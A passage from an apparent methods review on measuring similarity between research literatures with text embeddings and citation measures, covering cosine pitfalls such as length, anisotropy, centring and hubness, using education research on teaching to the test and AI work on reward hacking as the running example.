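Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and |u| is the length of u. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which usually have hundreds of coordinates. Because the cosine ignores length, researchers often normalise the vectors first, scaling each one to length 1. The cosine is then u · v.

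The meaning of a cosine similarity depends on the encoder. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* reports that random pairs of forum comments have an average cosine of 0.92 with one encoder, 0.52 with another and 0.11 with a third. A cosine of 0.6 between two comments would therefore be unusually low for the first encoder and unusually high for the third.

### Three ways to combine the comparisons

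There are at least three ways to get from individual papers to one number for two literatures:

1. Cosine of averages: average the vectors in each literature, then take the cosine of the two averages.
2. Mean over all pairs: take the cosine of every paper in one literature with every paper in the other, then average the results.
3. Share of cross-field nearest neighbours: put all the papers together, find the closest other paper to each, and count how often it comes from the other literature.

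These can disagree even in a tiny example. Suppose the first coordinate measures how much a paper is about incentives and the second how much it is about measurement. (Coordinates in real embeddings rarely have such clear meanings.) The school literature has one paper on each subject, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). One group of AI researchers has written two papers with the same vectors. A second group has written two that mix the subjects, with vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8).

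| Similarity to the school literature | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of averages | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean over all pairs | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Share of cross-field nearest neighbours | 100% | 50% |

The cosine of averages can't distinguish the two groups, because both averages point in the same direction as the school average. The mean over all pairs is higher for the second group. The first group's papers match the school papers exactly, but half of the pairs combine a paper on incentives with one on measurement and have a cosine of 0. The share of nearest neighbours is higher for the first group, because every paper has an exact counterpart in the other literature, while each of the second group's papers is closest to the group's other paper.

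The first two measures are closely related. If all the vectors have length 1, and a and b are the average vectors of the two literatures, then

mean over all pairs = |a| · |b| · cos(a, b)

A literature's average vector is longer when its papers' vectors point in similar directions, so the mean similarity over all pairs is higher for narrow literatures, whatever their subject.

The share of papers whose nearest neighbour is in the other literature depends on how many papers each literature has. If 900 papers on schools and 100 on AI were mixed completely at random, that share would be only about 18%, so 18% would be a sign of thorough mixing.

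A researcher looking for a remedy to borrow from education needs only a few papers that closely match a problem in AI, and an average similarity score over thousands of papers could hide them. An average is more useful for finding out whether two fields cover roughly the same subjects.

### What the encoder learned to place close together

An encoder's training determines what counts as similar. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method now known as word2vec, which trains a small network to predict either a word from its neighbors or the neighbors from the word. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. These can include opposites such as "rose" and "fell", which both fit in "test scores ___ last year". A study finding that bonuses improved teaching could therefore look very similar to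 one finding that they harmed it.

Later encoders produce a different vector for a word depending on the sentence it is in, but this alone doesn't make them good at comparing sentences. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) compared cosines with people's ratings of how similar two sentences were. Averaging the outputs of BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, gave a rank correlation of 0.55, lower than the 0.61 from averaging simpler word vectors. Training BERT on about a million pairs of sentences, each labelled by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, raised the correlation to 0.75. For an encoder trained this way, similar texts are roughly those that mean the same thing.

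Reimers and Gurevych also used a stricter test, with arguments from online debates about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. To count as similar, two arguments had to make similar claims for similar reasons. The encoder's similarity scores had a correlation of 0.74 with people's ratings when it was trained on arguments about all three topics, but only 0.51 on a topic left out of its training. Comparing an argument about schools with one about AI is even harder for an encoder, because the two arguments are about different topics.

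Other encoders learn from citations. Cohan, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *SPECTER*, trained an encoder on groups of three papers: a paper Q, a paper P⁺ that Q cites, and a paper P⁻ that Q doesn't cite. The loss is

max(d(Q, P⁺) − d(Q, P⁻) + 1, 0)

where d is the straight-line distance between two vectors. If the cited paper is at a distance of 2 and the uncited one at 2.5, the loss is 0.5. Training moves the vectors until the cited paper is closer by at least 1. Some of the uncited papers were random. Others were harder cases, which Q didn't cite but which a paper cited by Q did. Once trained, SPECTER needs only a title and abstract, so it can place a new paper that nobody has cited yet.

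SPECTER treats papers as similar if they are likely to cite each other. This helps find related work within a field but makes it harder to find links between fields. Researchers on schools and on AI may study the same problem without reading each other's work, as Kulikowski found with methods that have different names in different fields. Their papers would then supply few cited pairs for training, while many of the random uncited papers would come from distant fields. SPECTER may still rate their texts as similar, but its training tends to push them apart. The original version also learned mostly from computer science and biomedicine. Its successor, SPECTER2, learned from six million groups of three papers in 23 fields, according to *Citation Recommendation using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2025).

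Encoders for general use may learn from citations too. Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models* describes all-mpnet-base-v2 as a general-purpose encoder trained on more than a billion pairs of texts. Hugging Face's *all mpnet base v2* lists 116 million pairs of abstracts linked by citations and 726 million pairs of Reddit comments in the training data. A researcher who uses this encoder to measure similarity of meaning is also partly measuring which papers cite which.

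Treny Ortega compared ten encoders and found that they arranged the average vectors of 26 disciplines similarly, with a mean score of 0.94, where 1 means the same arrangement. Random groups of papers scored 0.63. But any two encoders had only about eight papers in common among the 25 closest to a given paper within the same discipline and five-year period. The cosine between two average vectors therefore probably depends less on the choice of encoder than the share of nearest neighbours does. This is less certain for two narrow literatures on gaming a measure, which may differ much less than medicine and physics do. Encoders can also produce similar results because they make the same mistakes.

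### Shared references and shared citations

Long before these encoders existed, researchers used citations to measure how closely papers were related. Bibliographic coupling, which dates from 1963, counts the references that two papers share. Co-citation, from 1973, counts the later papers that cite both. If c_ik is 1 when paper i cites paper k and 0 when it doesn't, then for papers i and j

coupling = Σ_k c_ik · c_jk

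co-citation = Σ_k c_ki · c_kj

Suppose a paper on schools has four references and a paper on reward hacking has nine. The only two they share are Campbell's paper on corrupted indicators and Holmström and Milgrom's model of an agent with several tasks, so their bibliographic coupling is 2. Of five later papers, three cite both the school paper and the AI paper, one cites only the school paper and one cites only the AI paper, so their co-citation count is 3. If neither paper cites the other, a measure based on direct citations gives 0.

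Papers with long reference lists tend to share more references. To correct for this, *Topic Is Not Agenda* (Yoo, 2026) divides the coupling by the square root of the product of the two list lengths. In the example, this gives 2 / √(4 × 9) = 0.33. The paper also leaves out references cited by more than 500 papers in the collection, because these link papers that have little else in common.

*StatCite* (2026) explains that coupling reflects how close two papers were when they were published, while co-citation reflects how later researchers used them. Coupling is fixed at publication, but co-citation can keep growing, even if later writers cite the two papers together only to reject the comparison between them.

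### How accurate are these measures?

Nobody has a correct map of science to check these measures against. In *A principled methodology for comparing relatedness measures for clustering publications*, Waltman, Boyack and colleagues (2019) therefore used text to check citation measures and citations to check text measures. They grouped nearly 700,000 papers in cell biology, condensed matter physics and economics by each citation measure, then calculated how similar the wording was within the groups.

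Bibliographic coupling produced better groups than direct citation, and co-citation produced the worst, partly because many papers had no co-citation links (from 14% in cell biology to 31% in economics). Combining all three citation measures worked about as well as coupling alone, or slightly better. Coupling's advantage over direct citation went against the expectation in *Citation-based clustering of publications using CitNetExplorer and VOSviewer* (2017) that direct citations would be more accurate because the other links are indirect. When Waltman and colleagues used citations to check the text measures, the best one counted shared terms and gave more weight to rare ones.

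This method works only if errors in text and citation measures have different causes. Two papers may share words by coincidence, and a researcher may cite a paper just because it was the first one they found, but these errors are probably unrelated. SPECTER, however, learned from citations, so its agreement with a citation measure such as bibliographic coupling is weaker evidence that either is right.

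Yoo tested newer encoders against citations. A computer used direct citations, bibliographic coupling and co-citation to sort 3.58 million papers into subfields, and then into much smaller groups that Yoo calls research agendas. Four encoders then found the nearest neighbours of 1.6 million of these papers. Depending on the encoder, 45% to 52% of the ten nearest neighbours were in the same subfield as the paper, but only 15% to 21% were in the same research agenda. By chance, fewer than 0.05% would have been in the same agenda.

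The low figure for agendas exaggerates the encoders' failure. Excluding agendas with only one paper, the average agenda had 19 papers, and fewer than half the papers were in the sample. For many papers, the sample therefore contained fewer than ten others from the same agenda, so even a perfect encoder couldn't have scored 100%. The drop from subfield to agenda still suggests that encoders are better at recognising a broad subject than a specific research question.

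SPECTER2 did worst of the four encoders, even though it was trained on citations and Yoo used citations to evaluate it. It is also older than the others and much smaller than at least two of them, so the result doesn't show that training on citations makes an encoder worse.

### When cosine is arbitrary

The cosine can also be misleading. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied the kind of model used to recommend films. Such a model gives each user and each item a vector, and predicts how much a user will like an item from the dot product of their vectors. Researchers often then compare items by the cosine of their vectors, although the model wasn't trained using cosines.

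Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their cosine is 0. A user with the vector (6, 2) gets predictions of 6 + 2 = 8 for the first item and 6 − 2 = 4 for the second. Now stretch the first axis of the item vectors by 3, and shrink the first axis of the user vectors by 3. The items become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the user becomes (2, 2). The predictions are still 6 + 2 = 8 and 6 − 2 = 4, but the cosine between the items is now

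(3 × 3 − 1 × 1) / (√10 × √10) = 0.8

If we instead shrink the items' first axis by a factor of 3 and stretch the users' by the same factor, the cosine is −0.8. The predictions are the same in all three cases, so we can't use them to determine which cosine is right.

Whether this matters depends on how the model was trained. The training loss usually includes a penalty on large numbers. If the penalty applies only to the predictions, as in one method that Steck and colleagues analysed, stretching the axes doesn't affect it, and the cosines are arbitrary. In the extreme case where the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one permitted choice of scale makes the cosine between any two different items 0. Another common method penalises the user vectors and the item vectors separately. Stretching one set then changes the total penalty, so training settles on a particular scale and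 the cosines are unique. But Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity.

Their proof covers only linear models, though they expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, where different layers may have different penalties. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning*, show that the same freedom exists whenever a model scores pairs by the dot product of vectors from two encoders, even if the encoders are deep networks. You can multiply the first encoder's vectors by any invertible matrix and make a compensating change to the second's without affecting any score.

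Language models that predict the next word compare a vector for the text so far with a vector for each possible word. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) gives a theorem about a family of models which, according to *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), includes these language models. If two models in the family make identical predictions, and one of them uses a sufficiently varied set of vectors, then an invertible matrix turns one model's text vectors into the other's. Such a matrix can stretch an axis, which can change the cosines between text vectors, so two models can make identical predictions and still give different cosines. The theorem doesn't establish how much the cosines differ between models that people train in practice.

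Training on the cosine solves this problem. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies to Steck and colleagues that the ambiguity disappears if the vectors have length 1 throughout training, as they do in many sentence encoders. Zhao and Li show that the only remaining freedom is then to rotate or reflect all the vectors together, which leaves every cosine unchanged. Normalising the vectors after training doesn't help, because stretching has already changed their directions. But Bouhsine goes too far in saying that the cosines of such encoders reflect genuine relationships in meaning. The training makes the cosine well defined, but what it measures still depends on which pairs of texts the encoder learned to place together.

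SPECTER has a different ambiguity. Its loss depends only on the distances between papers' vectors, and adding the same vector to all of them doesn't change those distances. For example, adding (3, 0) to (1, 1) and (1, −1) gives (4, 1) and (4, −1). These are still 2 apart, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.88. Cohan and colleagues trained with distance because cosine had worked less well, but other researchers often compare SPECTER's vectors by cosine.

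The point from which one measures angles can affect real comparisons between fields. Treny Ortega asked which of two disciplines had papers pointing in more widely spread directions. For 81% of the pairs of disciplines, at least two encoders consistently gave opposite answers. Measuring the angles from the average of all the papers instead reduced that share to 46%.

Even so, cosine often works well in practice. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders, using sentence pairs of known similarity. Ten of the encoders spread their vectors over many directions, and for these the best alternative to cosine raised the rank correlation by only 0.001 on average. For the other nine, whose vectors varied mainly along a few directions, it raised the correlation by 0.055. One of those nine had been trained on cosine,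 so training on cosine doesn't always prevent crowding.

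## What makes two literatures look alike when their subjects are not?

An average cosine similarity of 0.90 between papers on teaching to the test and papers on reward hacking may not show that the subjects are alike, because with some encoders the papers on teaching to the test would also score about 0.90 against papers on soil chemistry. The score can also be high because the texts are long, because both fields use the word "reward", or because a researcher found all the papers by searching for the same phrases. Researchers have measured several of these effects, but mostly in sentences, forum posts and images, so the sizes may be different for scientific papers.

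### A direction that every text shares

Some encoders crowd their vectors into a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. Suppose the vector of every text is

v = 0.95c + 0.31r

where c is a direction common to all texts and r is the text's own direction, at right angles to c. All three vectors have length 1. The cosine between two texts is then

0.95² + 0.31² · (r₁ · r₂) ≈ 0.90 + 0.10 · (r₁ · r₂)

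Two unrelated texts, for which r₁ · r₂ is about 0, score about 0.90, while two texts with a good deal in common, for which r₁ · r₂ is 0.5, score only 0.95. The scores remain in the right order, so this crowding doesn't matter to someone who only wants to find the closest papers. It misleads people who take 0.90 as a sign of closeness without checking what unrelated papers score.

The useful part of the cosine scale can be very small. *Weakly Supervised Adaptation of Scientific Embeddings for Exploratory Literature Mapping* (2026) mapped a collection of papers using SPECTER2, one of the encoders trained on citations. Keeping only the strong links required ignoring every pair with a cosine of 0.94 or less.

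Crowding is more harmful when the dominant part of the vector varies from text to text for reasons unrelated to meaning, because it then changes the order of the scores. The cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate, and *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) calculates how much each coordinate contributes for random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two layers of the language model XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates supplied about 99% of the average cosine. In one layer of BERT, removing one coordinate changed the scores so much that the new ones explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones. These coordinates mattered much less to the models' predictions than to the cosine, and they were strongly related to punctuation and token position. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising the vectors by subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing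 by its standard deviation, which brought the cosines closer to people's ratings of word similarity.

Parupudi offers a quick check for whole sentences, based on the share of total variance that comes from the single most variable coordinate. A share above 1% marks an encoder as crowded. Across the 19 encoders, the higher this share was, the more the best alternative measure tended to improve on cosine (rank correlation 0.86). The worst case was GPT-2, an early language model, where one coordinate accounted for 41% of the variance and random pairs of sentences had an average cosine of 0.996.

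To test whether crowding was the cause, Parupudi removed the ten directions in which each encoder's vectors varied most. On the crowded encoders, the average correlation between cosine and the correct answers rose from 0.32 to 0.42, and the other measures lost 87% of their advantage over cosine. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10%. On the encoders that weren't crowded, removing the top ten directions made cosine slightly worse, because those directions held information about meaning.

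An encoder can pass Parupudi's check and still give unrelated texts a high score, as BGE does with random forum comments. Researchers therefore also need to measure the scores of random pairs.

### The length of the texts

In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Fengming Liu and Mingyu Shu re-examined one of Liu's own findings. Liu had tested whether comments on two political Reddit forums became more alike after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, using the mean cosine over all pairs of comments in each month. Among conservatives on one forum, similarity had been falling, but after December 2022 it rose above its earlier trend by 0.0081. Among liberals on the other forum, it moved far less, so only the conservatives seemed to have started to sound alike.

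Liu and Shu suspected that comment length explained the result. The conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. To isolate the effect of length, they cut each of 20,000 comments of at least 150 words to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. With DeBERTa, the encoder in the original study, the mean cosine rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. This increase is eight times the effect Liu had reported, even though the comments were by the same people and on the same subjects at every length.

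Comment length explained the apparent change among conservatives. Similarity fell as their comments got shorter and stopped falling when the comments stopped getting shorter. The end of the decline looked like a rise when compared with a straight line drawn through the earlier decline.

Liu and Shu then ran a placebo test that kept only the lengths of the comments. They replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, from either forum and any month, and repeated the analysis fifty times. In their sample, the gap between the conservatives' change and the liberals' change was 0.0089. The random comments produced an average gap of 0.0072, or 81% of the gap in the sample. Another test used a single pool of 8,000 comments, cut to the lengths seen in each group and month, and reproduced 78% of the gap.

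When they compared comments only with others of similar length and averaged the results over five length bands, the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant with any of the three encoders.

Length affected the encoders very differently. In the cutting test, BGE's mean cosine rose from 0.452 to 0.612, a larger increase than DeBERTa's, although BGE was trained to compare sentences. The mean cosine for a third encoder, mpnet, stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. On answers from Stack Exchange, BGE was almost unaffected by length, while similarity under mpnet fell as answers grew to about 40 words. A researcher therefore can't assume that an encoder little affected by length on one collection will be little affected on another.

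The Stack Exchange data also showed that the error can arise when texts get longer. After the release of ChatGPT, the average answer grew from 103 to 109 words on one technical site and from 95 to 110 on another. Similarity under DeBERTa jumped on both sites, and the placebo reproduced the whole jump, which could easily have been mistaken for a sign that everyone was now writing like a chatbot.

Liu and Shu also looked at 31 studies that used embeddings to measure whether texts had become more alike. Twelve compared different periods, and as far as Liu and Shu could verify, none adjusted its similarity scores for length. The results may still be right, since text length may not have changed much in some of these studies. A comparison of two literatures carries the same risk if one field's abstracts are longer than the other's.

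Length may partly stand in for how many subjects a text covers. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) lengthened texts in several ways and found that the vectors crowded together more when the added sentences brought in new content than when the meaning stayed the same. If an encoder averages over a text that covers many subjects, the resulting vector tends to lie near the middle of the collection. Two abstracts of equal length can differ in how many subjects they cover, so matching on length may not remove the whole effect.

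### When the usual remedy backfires

A common remedy for crowding is centring, which means subtracting the average vector of the whole collection from every text's vector. Researchers then usually scale the results back to length 1, or take cosines, which has the same effect. This can put the scores in the wrong order. Suppose the average of a large collection is (1, 0), and compare two pairs of texts from it:

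| Pair | Cosine before centring | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) | 0.98 | −1 |
| (1, 0.2) and (1, 0.6) | 0.94 | 1 |

The texts in the first pair are closer together, but both are very near the average. Subtracting the average leaves two tiny vectors, (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), which point in opposite directions. The cosine depends only on direction, so the vectors' small size doesn't affect it.

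Liu and Shu found this problem in real data from a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which people wrote short stories with or without ideas from an AI. The stories written with AI ideas were more alike. All three encoders gave this result before centring, but the opposite after centring and rescaling. The AI-assisted stories were closer to the overall average, so rescaling exaggerated the small differences among them. Measuring the squared distance from each story to the average of its own group avoids the problem, because subtracting the same vector from every story leaves these distances unchanged. With this measure, the AI-assisted stories were again more alike.

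Centring reduced the disagreements that Treny Ortega found between encoders about which disciplines had more widely spread papers, but greater agreement doesn't show that the encoders are right. They still disagreed on 151 pairs of disciplines, and in 23 of these the disagreement was new or the encoders split differently than before centring.

### Hubs and common words

Hubness, the tendency of a few items to be near neighbours of very many others, affects the share of papers whose nearest neighbour is in the other literature. If one broad survey of AI safety is the nearest neighbour of 60 out of 200 papers on schools, the share for the school papers is at least 30%, even if no other AI paper resembles any of them.

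According to *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025), hubs arise partly because items near the centre of a collection are closer to everything else. In the least affected image case reported in *GICDM* (2026), the most frequent 1% of images appeared in other images' lists of five nearest neighbours over four times as often as the average image, while 10% of images never appeared. Without hubness, the most frequent 1% would appear slightly more than twice as often as the average image, and fewer than 1% of images would never appear. In simulated data, hubness grew with the number of coordinates. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work that found hubs in word and text embeddings too.

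A simple check is to count how often each paper appears as a neighbour, then see whether the result survives without the most frequent ones. One can also correct the scores. A method called cross-domain similarity local scaling replaces the cosine between papers x and y with

2cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

where r is a paper's average cosine with its nearest neighbours in the other literature. Suppose a school paper has a cosine of 0.75 with the AI survey and 0.70 with a specialised paper on reward hacking. If r is 0.8 for the survey and 0.6 for the specialised paper, their scores are 0.70 and 0.80, each minus the same r(x). The specialised paper is now the closer match.

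A word's frequency can also affect its similarity scores. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) used pairs of sentences containing the same word, such as "carry" in a sentence about luggage and in one about sound. They counted the word as having the same meaning in both if the cosine between its two BERT vectors was high enough. For the most common words, people judged the meaning to be the same in 54% of pairs, but only 25% met the cosine threshold. The vectors of a common word are more spread out, even after allowing for how many meanings it has. *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* (2023) suggests instead that the cosine is too low because common words have longer vectors.

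These results concern single words, and averaging over an abstract may weaken the effect. But a field that writes in everyday words like "test" and "school" could still look less similar to neighbouring fields than one that uses rarer terms. A researcher can check for this by matching the papers on word frequency and seeing whether the score changes.

### Words that two fields share

In psychology, "reinforcement" makes a behaviour more frequent, while in civil engineering it is often steel inside concrete. "Training" can mean a course for teachers or changing a network's weights. A measure that counts shared words treats the two senses of each word as the same. An encoder that uses the rest of the sentence can separate them, but perhaps not completely.

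In *Words as Gatekeepers*, Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2022) searched 12 million abstracts for words that have different meanings in different fields. They hid a word, had a language model suggest replacements, and grouped the replacements that tended to occur together. For "bias", the top suggestion was "skew" in statistics, "charge" in optoelectronics and "preference" in cognitive psychology. "Performance", "network" and "power" also had specialised uses that varied by field. One could use the same method to check a comparison between schools and AI. If the model replaces "reward" with "prize" in one literature and "score" in the other, the shared word is weak evidence that the papers discuss the same thing.

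Sometimes fields share a word because one took it from the other. Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, point out that AI researchers borrowed "learning", "attention" and "memory" from the study of minds and brains, while brain researchers borrowed "encoding" and "information processing" from computing. They consider the two technical meanings of "attention" only superficially similar. In psychology it means prioritizing some signals over others, while in a language model it is a calculation that assigns weights to the words in a text.

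Much of the AI literature also discusses psychology directly. *A Review of Incorporating Psychological Theories in LLMs* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) organizes such work by stage of model development. *The Incomplete Bridge* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,962 papers on language models from leading AI conferences and one journal, and found that 1,006 of them, about a quarter, cited at least one psychology paper that wasn't also classed as computer science. If a paper on reward hacking describes its results in terms of cheating and self-image, its text will resemble research on human dishonesty whether or not the comparison is right. The resemblance then shows that someone has already drawn the analogy, but it isn't further evidence for it.

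Papers on inoculation prompting, for example, share vocabulary with papers on vaccination, although the two methods work differently.

A borrowed word can bring a useful idea with it, so ignoring every such link would be wrong. A reasonable check is to repeat the comparison using only AI papers that don't cite the other field. This removes explicit borrowing, but not words like "attention" that AI researchers now use without thinking of psychology.

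Abstracts also resemble each other because researchers write them in similar ways. Suppose two abstracts each contain 20 different words, leaving aside words like "the", and share eight: "study", "sample", "results", "significant", "regression", "effect", "model" and "suggest". If every word counts equally, their cosine is 8/20, or 0.40, even if one is about crop yields and the other about divorce. If the shared words have a weight of 0.2 and the others a weight of 1, the cosine falls to 0.03. This is why word-count measures usually give more weight to rare words. Encoders don't necessarily do this, and a shared statistical method can affect the wording throughout an abstract. Researchers can check for this by comparing one of the literatures with papers on an unrelated subject that use the same methods.

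### How the papers were chosen

If a researcher searches both education journals and AI conference papers for "gaming the metric", the two sets of papers will look similar partly because they all contain that phrase. Removing the phrase before encoding the texts helps, but papers that use it may also share other vocabulary. A stronger check is to run the same search in a third field, such as hospital management. If those papers are just as close to the AI papers as the education papers are, the similarity score isn't evidence of anything specific to education.

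Choosing papers by their citations causes a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues kept only AI papers that cited psychology and the psychology papers that those AI papers cited. This suited their study of how AI researchers use psychology. But anyone who used these papers to measure how closely the two fields are linked would find a link in every paper, because the researchers had removed those that had none.

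The catalogue also affects which papers are available. Lucy and colleagues describe their collection as weighted towards science and technology. They took about 50,000 abstracts from each subfield so that large subfields wouldn't dominate, and added text from Wikipedia when estimating general word frequencies. Treny Ortega included only papers with abstracts of at least 50 words that OpenAlex listed as English. A rule like this could leave out many reports on school testing while keeping nearly all AI conference papers. The remaining education papers might then be the ones most like AI papers in style.

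Errors in the catalogue may matter less. When Treny Ortega removed duplicates and suspicious records, the share of nearest neighbours on which two encoders agreed rose only from 30.6% to 31.4%. But this tested agreement between encoders, and a few hundred misclassified papers could still distort a comparison between two small literatures.

### Fields of different sizes

A larger field offers more chances of a close match, even between unrelated papers. Suppose each paper is represented by a vector with 768 coordinates that points in a random direction. The cosine between two of these vectors is usually within about 0.04 of zero. The highest cosine between one paper and 100 others averages about 0.09, and with 10,000 others it averages about 0.14. To avoid this effect, researchers can draw the same number of papers from each field, repeat the draw many times and average the results.

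Citation measures have a related difficulty, which is how to adjust for the number of references. Suppose that, from a pool of a million works, the school literature cites 4,000. A large AI topic cites 10,000 works from the same pool, including 100 that the school literature also cites. A small AI topic cites 1,000, including 30 that the school literature also cites.

| Measure | Large AI topic | Small AI topic |
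|---|---|---|
| Shared references | 100 | 30 |
| Shared references divided by √(product of the list sizes) | 0.0158 | 0.0150 |
| Shared references as a multiple of the number expected by chance | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The large topic scores much higher on the first measure and slightly higher on the second, but the small topic scores three times as high on the third. The overlap expected by chance is the product of the two list sizes divided by the size of the pool, which is 40 for the large topic and 4 for the small one. All three calculations are correct, but the first shows how much reading is shared, while the third shows how unusual the overlap is and can be unreliable when the expected number is very small. A researcher who reports only one should explain why it suits the question.

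### Maps on a page

People often show how similar literatures are on a map, with each paper as a dot. A flat map can't show all the distances correctly. Three literatures can be equally far from each other at the corners of an equilateral triangle, but there is nowhere to put a fourth that same distance from each of them. If four equally distant literatures are placed at the corners of a square, the diagonal pairs look 41% further apart than the pairs along the sides. With hundreds of coordinates and thousands of papers, the distortion can be much worse.

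Maps can also show groups that mean nothing. *Using Natural Language Processing Techniques to Extract Information* (Elton, Turakhia and colleagues, 2019) used t-SNE, a popular method that tries to keep near neighbours together, to map the names of chemicals used in explosives research. Some names formed small clusters, but the clusters didn't seem to reflect what the names meant. Treny Ortega had a similar problem without drawing a map. Weak links between groups of nearby papers seemed to show that a discipline had split into separate topics, but artificial data with no topics produced the same weak links. A map is useful for finding papers to read, but any claim about distance should be based on the original vectors.

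### The same mechanism in different words

All the errors so far can make unrelated literatures look alike, but related papers can also look unrelated when they describe the same process in different vocabularies. Kulikowski measured this second error with 109 papers from 18 families of mathematical methods. Each family included papers from different fields that solve the same problem, such as ranking web pages and ranking sports teams. Other papers came from the same fields but used different mathematics.

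Kulikowski ranked all pairs of papers from different fields by similarity and scored each ranking by its average precision. This score is 1 if every true match comes before every false one and about 0.04 if the order is random. Comparing abstracts gave scores between 0.095 and 0.226, depending on the method. SPECTER scored lowest, as would be expected from its training on citations.

A language model then described what each paper computes, without naming the field or any standard method. Comparing these descriptions by their words alone raised the score from 0.222 to 0.513. In a separate test with a different language model, Kulikowski compared descriptions that kept the field's vocabulary with descriptions that left it out. For simple word counting, most of the improvement came from describing the computation, and the further gain from removing the field's vocabulary was too small to be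 sure of. For SPECTER, removing that vocabulary raised the score from 0.151 to 0.255, a larger gain than the description itself gave.

In another experiment, a language model wrote two versions of each of ten papers. One moved the same computation to a different field, and the other kept the field but changed the computation. The original abstracts had an average cosine of 0.50 with the first version and 0.55 with the second, so changing the field reduced similarity slightly more than changing the computation did. For the new descriptions, the averages were 0.72 and 0.46.

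The descriptions also turn up many false leads. Kulikowski searched a larger collection of 501 papers and set aside the known matches. Three language models judged the 30 closest remaining pairs and accepted only eight by majority vote, though they accepted none of 30 random pairs. The method also depends on a language model describing each paper correctly, and it is probably easier to apply to a well-defined calculation than to an explanation of why teachers or AI models cheat.

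*SemCSE-Multi* (2025) instead gives each paper several vectors for different aspects chosen by the user. This could help a researcher compare two papers' claims about causes without also comparing their subjects, provided the model can separate those claims from the subjects.

### A checking procedure

To use literature similarity as evidence, a researcher should decide on the papers, encoders and measures before seeing any scores, and then carry out at least these checks:

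1. **Matched random papers.** Draw random papers from education and from AI, with the same years and types of publication as the papers under study, and calculate their similarity. Report how far the two literatures exceed this baseline.

2. **Length.** Compare papers within bands of similar length. Then replace each paper with a random one of the same length from the combined collection, as Liu and Shu did with comments, and see how much of the result remains.

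3. **Several encoders.** Include some that weren't trained on citations, and report all the results. Give every encoder the same passage, short enough that none of them cuts it off. Agreement is reassuring only up to a point, since DeBERTa and BGE both gave longer Reddit comments higher scores.

4. **Masking.** Remove the search terms, the names of the fields and any borrowed technical words, and repeat the comparison. If the similarity disappears, it depended on vocabulary. The two literatures might still share a mechanism, so it is worth also trying descriptions like Kulikowski's.

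5. **A placebo field.** Compare each literature with one that has the same style and methods but no obvious connection to the proposed mechanism. Research on class size could stand in for research on teaching to the test, and ordinary work on reinforcement learning for work on reward hacking.

The last check is most useful with placebos on both sides. Suppose the mean cosines over all pairs are as follows (the numbers are invented):

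| | Reward hacking | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching to the test | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Class size | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Papers on reward hacking are more similar than ordinary reinforcement learning papers to research on both teaching to the test and class size, perhaps because they discuss people more. Their similarity score is 0.04 higher for teaching to the test and 0.02 higher for class size. Only the difference between these gaps, 0.02, is specific to the pairing of reward hacking with teaching to the test, which originally scored 0.58.

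This calculation also deals with the direction that every text shares. If all the vectors have length 1, and a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂ are the average vectors of the two education literatures and the two AI literatures, the result equals

(a₁ − a₂) · (b₁ − b₂)

Anything that contributes the same vector to every paper cancels out, without the rescaling that caused problems after centring. Differences in length or vocabulary between the literatures don't cancel, so the other checks are still needed.

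To test whether 0.02 could be chance, the researcher can shuffle the education papers between the two education groups many times and recalculate the result each time. If shuffled groups often give 0.02 or more, the comparison has found no specific likeness between teaching to the test and reward hacking. Before treating this as evidence against a shared mechanism, the researcher should run the same procedure on two literatures known to share one under different names, such as Kulikowski's papers on ranking web pages and sports teams. If the method misses that connection, it could easily miss others.

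## Can text similarity show that two failures share a mechanism?

Suppose a researcher has run all the checks in the previous section, and papers on reward hacking still come out closer to papers on teaching to the test than the placebo fields do. To conclude that the two failures share a mechanism, meaning that the same kind of causal process produces both, the researcher has to reason in three steps:

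1. The texts are similar, so their topics are similar.
2. The topics are similar, so the texts explain the failures in similar ways.
3. The explanations are similar, so the failures have the same kind of cause.

The first step is fairly safe once length and shared vocabulary are controlled for. In Yoo's test of encoders, about half of a paper's nearest neighbours came from its own subfield, far more than expected by chance.

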